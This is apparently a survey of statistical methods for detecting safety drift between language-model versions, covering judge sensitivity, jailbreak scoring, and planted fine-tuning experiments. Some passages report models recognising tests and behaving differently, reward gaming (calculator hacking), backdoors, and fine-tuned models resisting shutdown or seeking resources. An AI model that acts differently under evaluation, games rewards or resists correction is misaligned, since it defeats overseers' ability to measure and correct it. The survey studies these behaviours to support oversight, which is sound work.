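An adaptive method can direct repeated runs to the prompts whose results are least certain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how many prompts in a test have a pass rate above a given threshold. It needed 43–44% fewer runs on two tests of AI agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed 54–84% fewer runs at thresholds of 80% or lower, but saved few at 95% because the model refused nearly all the requests and the method kept rechecking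 the same prompts.

To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues gave both the same adaptively chosen prompts. In a simulation with very few runs, this identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% when the prompts were taken in order. The savings apply to a fixed set of prompts. The developer also can't simply average the results to get a harmful-answer rate, because adaptive selection overrepresents uncertain prompts.

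Harder prompts may reduce the amount of data needed more than any other change. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 answers per version, less than a tenth of the number needed for 1% to 2%. Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails against a given model, that failure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a fixed test for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers. These success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them on models known to be safe and unsafe. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence, however high its success rate. The result also describes risk under attack, which may change differently from risk in ordinary use.

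### Many metrics at once

A release usually comes with many safety scores. If a developer tracks 50 independent metrics, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The chance is lower if the metrics rise and fall together, but several may then give false alarms at once.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of metrics. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, applied it to between 30 and 190 concepts for most models. With 50 metrics and an overall limit of 5%, each metric gets a limit of 0.1%, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 5,000 answers per metric instead of 2,300. The correction limits false alarms however the metrics are related, but it is stricter than necessary if they are closely correlated.

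The equivalent for 50 CUSUM charts is to make false alarms 50 times rarer on each. By the first-order rule, this adds log 50 to the threshold and about 1,000 answers to the delay. A developer can therefore track many metrics if it collects enough answers for each one. Splitting one sample of 2,300 answers into 50 categories leaves 46 in each, which is far too few.

Another approach is to retest only the metrics that raise an alarm. Testing 50 unchanged metrics at the 5% level produces 2.5 false alarms on average. If the developer retests those metrics on fresh answers at the 1% level, the expected number falls to 0.025. But a real shift now has to raise an alarm in both tests, so with 80% power in each, the developer would detect it only 64% of the time. For the most serious harms, it is better to choose a few metrics in advance and test them with larger samples.

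### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

Kaur replaces the usual 5% limit, which has no particular connection to the harm errors cause, with one derived from the harm of releasing an unsafe model and the harm of delaying a safe one. If the first harm is L times the second, the developer should release the model only when the odds that its risk is elevated are below 1 to L.

Suppose L is 100 and the odds start out even. The test then has to lower the odds a hundredfold. If every answer is safe, it takes 915 prompts to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by that much. It takes 9,204 prompts if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower. The rarer a harm is, the less practical it is to justify a release with clean test results alone.

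The same reasoning applies to alarms. A developer should investigate when the probability of a harmful shift exceeds 1/(1 + L), where L is now how many times worse it is to miss a shift than to investigate needlessly. If L is 20, the limit is about 5%. A developer who expects a harmful shift in one release out of ten is above that limit before testing, so they should investigate every release unless the test results bring the probability below it. With a significance test, they would investigate only if the results were strong evidence of a shift.

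For continuous monitoring, the threshold should balance the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay. Suppose an investigation costs C, harmful changes occur at a rate H per tested answer, and each tested answer that passes between a change and its detection costs c. The average cost per answer is then roughly C/γ + Hc(log γ)/D, which is lowest when

γ = CD/(Hc).

Suppose the developer tests one in every hundred answers served and wants to detect a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%. For each answer tested between the rise and its detection, users receive on average one additional harmful answer. If an investigation is as bad as 50 harmful answers and a change occurs once per 100,000 tested answers, the best time to false alarm is about 20,000 tested answers. If each harmful answer is ten times as serious, the best time falls to about 2,000.

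The hard part is agreeing on how bad a missed shift is compared with a false alarm. The developer pays for investigations and delayed releases, while users and the public bear much of the harm from missed shifts, so a regulator would probably choose a larger L and accept more false alarms. Different responses can have different thresholds, however. A low threshold could be enough to collect a few thousand more test answers, which is cheap, while withdrawing a model could require a much higher one.

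## Measurement studies: prompts, judges and test conditions

A safety score can change even when the model stays the same. Studies from 2025 and 2026 traced such changes to the prompts, the random sampling of answers, the test software and the judge. Rewording the system prompt or the judge's instructions can move an overall rate by 20 percentage points or more, while random sampling moves it by only about one point on a test of several hundred questions.

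### Prompts, sampling and software

*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological research questions, measured how the system prompt affects refusal rates. Five models answered 36 questions under four system prompts. The Anthropic models' refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, or two to three questions. The other models' rates moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of a system prompt that explicitly stressed safety restrictions.

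Framing also affects how models respond to a request. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models and found that presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 points. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the largest framing effect was a 30-point rise in compliance.

Misalignment scores can be just as sensitive to how a prompt presents the same text. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful text into a model's prompt either as example answers or as a document. In a sample about sports, human raters judged 26.3% of the model's answers misaligned after the examples and 1.3% after the document.

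In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied random variation by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of each word, and the seed fixes the random draw. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. When only the seed varied, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

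Most of these flips cancel out in the overall rate. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer had a 9.7% chance of differing from the prompt's majority label, so random sampling gives the compliance rate over all 876 prompts a standard error of at most about one percentage point. The flips matter more to a developer who tracks individual prompts, because one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse next time.

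Setting the temperature to zero would reduce the flips, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single score is 1/4. Two thirds of that comes from randomness in the answers, which repeated runs can average out. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from which questions are in the test, so repeats can't reduce it. The average score may also change, and would then no longer describe the model at its normal temperature.

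Even at temperature 0, an answer can depend on how many requests the server processes together, because batch size affects rounding in the calculations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels on three small models. Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found only 17 to be genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected share ranged from zero to 2.39%. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, 22 changes recurred with standard serving software and none occurred with a setting that makes results independent of batching. An effect of 0.16% is negligible for a model that fails on 10% of prompts, but it exceeds the entire failure rate of a model that fails on 0.1%.

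The software that runs and scores the test can introduce larger errors. In an analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Messing estimated how much a model's score depends on its specific pairing with a harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. The standard deviation of this effect was 3.5 points. By the earlier rule, if the two versions' errors are unrelated, the difference between them across harnesses must be about four times this, or 14 points, to be detected reliably, even with unlimited tasks.

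Scoring software also changes over time. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audited a safety leaderboard for robot-control models and found a defect that could make more capable models look less safe. The maintainers had revised the scoring program, but 26 of the 30 entries still had scores consistent with the old one. A comparison of old and new entries could therefore contain the same kind of break as Anthropic's revised tests. The audit recommends publishing the evaluator and simulator versions with each score and keeping logs detailed enough to re-score old runs.

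### How much depends on the judge

The scoring method can change a result almost completely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. One type of attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a keyword rule, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to an AI judge with a detailed rubric. The keyword rule counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and many responses merely restated the request.

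The number of attempts also has to stay the same. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A version tested with more attempts will therefore look less safe.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, then scored those answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

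| Model tested | Lowest harmful-answer rate | Highest harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The average gap was 13.4 points. Some instructions differed in structure or gave the judge an expert persona, but rewording alone caused gaps of up to 20.1 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test and accounted for most of the variation. Their harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The chemical and biological rate averaged only 5.5%, so 4.3 points is still a large relative change. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions gave the most accurate scores.

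Developers should use the same instructions when comparing two model versions, but the size of the measured difference can still depend on which instructions they choose. Sonnet 4.6's harmful-answer rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's under one set of instructions and 16.7 points higher under another.

Replacing the judge model can have a similar effect. Two judges in Larsen's study labelled the same 35,005 answers. One classed 5.6% as full compliance and the other 8.3%, so a developer who switched judges between releases could see measured harmful compliance rise by about half. A single judge can also be inconsistent. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, but the judge labelled the identical answers differently for nine of those prompts.

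A judge may also refuse to give a score. In one task in *JudgeSense* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge declined about a quarter of requests to rate the relevance of medical documents, while a Claude Haiku judge declined none. Rewording the instructions can change which answers a judge will score, so excluding unscored answers can shift the measured rate. Developers should therefore report the judge's refusals separately.

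### What the error bars leave out

Much of the statistical work on AI tests starts from Miller's 2024 paper, which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with each score and comparing two models by their differences on each question. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing reduces the standard error of the difference as much as doubling the number of questions would. Accounting for related questions can change the standard error even more. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, doing so tripled the standard error.

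*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to more than two models. This is useful for a series of releases, because eight releases make 28 possible pairs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the gap between two models that get about half the questions right has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores that both answered the same questions. Either pairing the answers by question or averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

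Wang's distinction affects how to read a series of scores. If a developer asks the same questions at every checkpoint, the score fluctuates only because the answers vary. A steady series can therefore make the score look like a more precise estimate of behaviour on other questions than it is.

Averaging over consecutive checkpoints can make real differences easier to detect. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 coding tasks. Pairing the results gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. However, averaging also makes it harder to tell when an abrupt change happened.

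Wang's analysis covers two sources of noise, but neither includes the judge. When Messing accounted for variation from judges, prompt wording and other choices, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology, so they would need to be 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's result as 40–60%, but the current version of Messing's paper gives 53–70%.

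In the safety application, three judges scored 141 answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, which seems to conflict with Zhang's large swings. Part of the explanation may be that this figure covers only wording effects shared by all judges. Wording effects that differed between judges accounted for another 12.4%, and a single-judge test like Zhang's would include them in full. Three judges are too few to estimate the variation among judges precisely.

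Collecting more data can make error bars more misleading. Messing had AI judges compare pairs of chatbot answers and calculated each 95% confidence interval from a single judge and prompt wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average result across all judges and wordings, because they had narrowed around results specific to one judge and one wording.

### Did the system or the judge drift?

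Developers often monitor a deployed system with a judge run by another company, which may update the judge without notice. A fall in scores could then mean either that the system has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops a method to distinguish these cases.

In Li's set-up, a cheap judge scores every item the system produces, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. An e-process, the running bet described earlier, raises the main alarm if quality falls. Li adds an anchor set of 200 fixed items with human ratings. After every fifth new item, the strong judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the strong judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

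A second e-process bets on such a shift. Li converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1,

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2,

and compares it with g₀, the average for the original judge. Each re-scored anchor multiplies the wealth of one bet by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) and that of another by 1 − λ(g₀ − g), where λ is the size of the bet. The bets gain if the judge becomes stricter or more lenient, respectively. With five rating scales there are ten bets, and the anchor alarm comes when any of them reaches 100. This limits the probability that the anchors ever raise a false alarm to 10%.

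The attribution rule then compares the times of the two alarms, using a waiting period called the guard window:

- If neither alarm comes, the verdict is "none".
- If the main alarm comes and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the verdict is "system".
- In all other cases, including an anchor alarm on its own, the verdict is "judge".

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores that the main alarm monitors. If the main alarm goes off first, the developer has to wait for the anchor results before attributing the drop to the system.

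Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each run had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. In one test, the strong judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method identified a judge change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The median delay on HelpSteer2 was about 500 items, or roughly 100 re-scored anchors. With only 50 anchors and a re-score after every 20th item, the method caught the change in 7% of runs.

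Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A z-test repeated after every new score raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, had a threshold calibrated on unchanged streams. It detected the Gemini update in 40% of TL;DR runs but only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs, no more often than it raised false alarms on unchanged streams. The anchor e-process detected the update in 97% of HelpSteer2 runs by the same count, which excludes alarms raised before the change.

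The Gemini update was unlikely to be mistaken for a decline in the system, because it made the judge more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores. Li therefore also tested a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the system became worse at the same time. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdict was "judge" in 110 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. With a window of 50 items, the HelpSteer2 count fell to 91.

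A "judge" verdict doesn't show that the system is unchanged, because the rule also gives that verdict when both the judge and the system have changed. The developer still has to compare old and new outputs using a single judge. The method can also miss a decline in the system. When only the system became worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

The anchors can go out of date too. Li notes that people need to re-label them if the standard of quality changes. They also need to label new examples if the system's output stops resembling the anchors. For example, a judge might score short chatbot answers as before but score a new agent's long action logs incorrectly. Anchors made up of chatbot answers would not reveal this. Li also pools the anchors across topics, so a change that affects only one topic is harder to detect.

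Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on safety tests, where harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random set of 200 anchors would contain about two harmful ones, so a safety team should deliberately include many harmful and borderline answers. In Messing's safety data, judges mostly disagreed about the 6% of answers that were borderline.

### When models recognize tests

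A perfectly stable test and judge can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the test prompts, answers those harmfully at rate r₁, and answers the rest harmfully at rate r₂, as it does in real use. The measured rate is then

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

If r₁ is 0.2%, r₂ is 2% and the model recognizes 20% of the prompts, the measured rate is 1.64%. If the next version recognizes 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.56%, even though its behaviour in use is the same. If the rate in use instead rose from 2% to 7.4% as recognition rose to 80%, the measured rate would stay at 1.64%. No change-point method would find a shift in that measured rate, and collecting more answers from the same test would only make the estimate of 1.64% more precise.

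There is good evidence that models can distinguish many tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. The classifiers for all six distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance, though the two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being tested. Whether an answer mentioned it was almost unrelated to the classifier's score for that prompt.

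A model's awareness of being tested can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues found possible or explicit signs of it in 0.9% of answers from the base version of Olmo 3 32B, 3.4% from the version after the first round of fine-tuning and 6.1% from the final reasoning version. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well frontier models recognize tests, cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about being tested while it was being trained only to improve its capabilities. A developer could therefore make a model more aware of tests without intending to.

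The evidence about how much test awareness affects safety scores is weaker. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to detect a test and its tendency to act differently varied independently, so an awareness score can't be used to correct a safety score. Still, Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested.

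Developers can track a model's awareness of being tested alongside its safety score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested, and separately asks it to tell tests from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the Beam language model, compares the rate of unprompted mentions in the developer's tests with the rate in real traffic. A jump in either measure between versions is a reason to distrust an improved safety score. A low rate of mentions is weaker evidence that the score is reliable because, as the Beam report notes, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

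A better check is to use prompts that don't look like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next response. They then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The model's awareness of being tested may not be the main reason for this gap, since the reused prompts are also unusually difficult and unrepresentative.

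Simulated deployment can still miss a large change. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that calculator hacking, a form of gaming the training reward, would occur at a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

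## Controlled experiments: changes planted between versions

Researchers who deliberately change a model can check whether a detection method detects the change. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) trained three models to be toxic and counted how many prompts a sequential test needed to distinguish them from the originals. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained two models on medical advice containing known proportions of harmful advice. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared models with compressed copies, which store numbers less precisely to save money and may lose some accuracy. They measured accuracy rather than safety, but their test works for any pass-or-fail score.

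### Comparing versions question by question

When two versions answer the same questions, most results are the same, and the questions with matching results provide no evidence about which version is better. Kübler and colleagues therefore count only the questions whose results changed, using a variant of McNemar's 1947 test. The table shows their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and a copy that stores part of its working memory as 8-bit numbers.

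| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy right | 11,139 | 395 |
| Compressed copy wrong | 453 | 8,295 |

The copy lost 453 questions and gained 395, a net loss of 58 out of 20,282, or 0.29%. If compression did no harm, each of the 848 changed results was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the probability of 453 or more losses was 2.5%.

An unpaired comparison would not have detected the gap of 0.29 percentage points, because the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size is about 0.49 points. Pairing reduces the standard error to √848/20,282, or 0.14 points. An unpaired comparison would need nearly twelve times as many questions to be as precise.

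Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can confidently attribute even a 0.3% loss to real degradation, which seems a little strong for this example. They ran three tests: the one above, one that looks for the worst-affected benchmark, and one that combines the results of all the benchmarks. The three probabilities were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Their rule flags a model if any of them is below 5%, which could allow false alarms up to 15% of the time. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold for each test would have to be about 1.7%. The evidence is much stronger for slightly larger losses. Another compressed copy of the same model lost 0.61%, and a copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79%. If compression did no harm, each of these results would have a probability of less than 1 in 50,000.

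In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) proposes a useful check on such claims, which divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect the observed gap 80% of the time. For the 0.29% loss, the ratio is about 0.5. A developer would need about 40,000 questions to detect losses of this size reliably.

The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the two versions are. Across 40 pairs of different models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. A compressed copy resembles its original far more closely, which explains the twelvefold reduction. Successive releases of one model probably fall in between.

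The same totals can therefore provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose the old version gives 4 harmful answers to 1,000 requests and the new one gives 9 to the same requests. If the new version repeats all four old failures and adds five, all five changes are for the worse, which has a 1/32 (about 3%) probability of happening by chance. If none of the failures overlap, nine changes are for the worse and four are for the better, and the probability of a split at least that bad by chance is 13%.

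Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them, it was always right or always wrong. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the changed results for one compressed copy and 89% for another. Safety testers should be more careful, because if they drop every request that the old version always handles safely, they won't notice when a new version starts to fail on one.

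### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Kübler and colleagues' test needs a sample size fixed in advance. Richter and colleagues built one that an auditor can check after every prompt. It is a form of testing by betting, in which a small neural network, φ, chooses the bets. The network converts each score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

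1. Send the next prompt to both the baseline version and the current one, and score each answer from 0 to 1. Call the baseline's score b and the current version's score b′.
2. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance for small changes.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms, raise the alarm and stop.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible.

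The network learns only from earlier prompts, which the false-alarm guarantee requires. If both versions produce the same distribution of scores and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average. The bets are then fair, so the false-alarm limit holds by Ville's inequality.

With pass-or-fail scores and no tolerance, the wealth changes only when the two versions get different results, so this test uses the same evidence as McNemar's test. If the harmful-answer rate rises from 1% to 2% and four fifths of the old failures persist, the best fixed bet multiplies the wealth by 1.71 for each new failure and by 0.29 for each old failure that disappears. With that bet, the wealth would take about 760 prompts on average to reach 20. The network has to learn the bet from the data, so the test would take longer.

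The tolerance is meant for auditors who don't want an alarm for every trivial difference. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest gap in average φ that any allowed network could produce. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1. The false-alarm limit therefore still holds for changes within the tolerance.

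To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They scored the toxicity of the models' text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier, and ran 48 tests per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts in each. A few hundred prompts were enough to detect the clearly altered checkpoints. For the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the detection rate reached almost 80%, so about one test in five missed the change even after 2,000 prompts. Results for the other two models were similar.

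The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model. Richter and colleagues also compared their test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, repeated after every batch. In 24 runs on each of the three models, their test raised one false alarm in total and the repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised four. There were too few runs to establish a difference, and the mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the 5% limit.

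In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks such as translation and mathematics, and toxicity increased as a side effect. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five altered models in every run. The most toxic had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was even more toxic than a version of Llama tuned to refuse less. A developer who monitored only the skills being trained would have missed the increase in toxicity.

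The tolerance is hard to set, however. Richter and colleagues based one value, 0.0038, on the distance between two sampling settings of the original Llama. But their estimates of the distance to two of the toxic checkpoints kept rising as they added data, right up to the full dataset, so the measured distance depends partly on how much data the auditor has. It also can't easily be converted into harmful answers per thousand, which a regulator would probably want to limit.

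An alarm from this test can also mean that a model has improved, so an auditor has to look at the scores to tell whether it got better or worse. When the researchers compared Llama 3 with a better translator, Aya 23, the test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Random noise in the scores slowed detection but did not lower the eventual detection rate. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts would seldom activate them.

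### Measuring a model that has not changed

In a null test, the analyst measures an unchanged model twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kübler and colleagues did this by running Llama 3.1 8B again with the same settings, then with different software, on fewer chips and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed, even with random sampling turned off. Losses and gains nearly balanced, with 163 losses and 168 gains in the exact rerun, for example.

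The share of changed results is therefore a poor sign of harm on its own. One compressed copy of this model changed 8.7% of results, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, which shows no sign of harm. Another changed 9.0%, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, which is strong evidence of harm. A rule that flagged any copy with more than 5% changed results would flag both. Drift measures that count requests whose type of outcome changed, like the one in *RADE*, should be compared with a rerun of the old version.

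Kaplan built a null test into every measurement by having each model answer every question twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. When the AI judge scored the same 600 replies again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

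However, two samples from the same server can't reveal differences between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different server instances, its readings varied by up to about 3 points. In one comparison, the model scored 2.8 points less aligned on the later server, and the interval excluded zero. The gap shrank to 0.3 points after Kaplan removed replies that took no position, such as those that misunderstood the question, so it may partly come from how the judge labelled confused replies. A developer who tested the old version on one server in March and the new one on another in June could mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

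Software errors can cause much larger shifts. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the copy in different software, which suggested a bug in the serving program. The paired test correctly detected the drop in measured accuracy but couldn't identify its cause.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, describes a null test for the software itself. The test uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller model propose words that the full model accepts or rejects. With the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any larger difference in quality must come from an error in the code. The test exposed two such errors during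 development. A developer who changes the model and the serving software together could do a similar test by running the old weights on the new software. If the old version's score shifts too, the new weights can't be the whole explanation.

### Planting drift in known doses

To find out how small a change a test can detect, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100% and keeping the rest of the training the same. Kaplan compared the harmful versions with the one trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone. If the unmodified model had been the baseline, some of that drop would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful advice.

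The test questions were unrelated to medicine. Thirty tested whether the model would decline to gain more resources, access or influence than its task required, a topic Kaplan calls self-interest. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases, making 180 prompts per topic. The test also included 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases.

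Kaplan treated questions rather than paraphrases as observations, because correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three.

The minimum drift detectable at 80% power depended on the model and its settings. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen with reasoning gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and a small drop was easier to detect. On harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points, so a 10-point rise in compliance from one version to the next could go undetected.

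The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the same model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

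Llama and Qwen without reasoning drifted further as the harmful share rose. The effect also occurred outside medicine, as risky financial advice lowered Llama's score by 41 points compared with prudent advice.

A single overall score would have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions and measured a fall of 12 points. A smaller fall is expected on retesting when an analyst picks a measure because it moved a lot, since chance probably contributed to the move. A developer who searches many metrics for a shift should therefore estimate its size again with new questions.

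Other evidence also favours separate scores. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different patterns of bad behaviour. They warn that most studies of misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning follow an evaluation whose results depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. Kaplan notes that the original evaluation had only eight questions.

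### How reasoning settings can hide a change

The most important result in Kaplan's table concerns the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice. Its self-interest drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on, too small to detect, but 30 points with reasoning off, even though the weights were the same. The model also gave harmful answers to 2% of medical questions when it reasoned first and 42% when it didn't.

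With reasoning on, the test's 90% interval put the drift within 3 points of zero, although the interval doesn't allow for variation between servers. The risk parameter had hardly moved in that setting, so the test did not exactly fail, but the parameter had moved a great deal with reasoning off. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have no warning for customers who turn it off to save time and money.

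A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the drift at the 75% dose was about 5 points, compared with 21 without reasoning. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to reduce the drift, from 23 points to 15 in a separate run, but this result is less certain.

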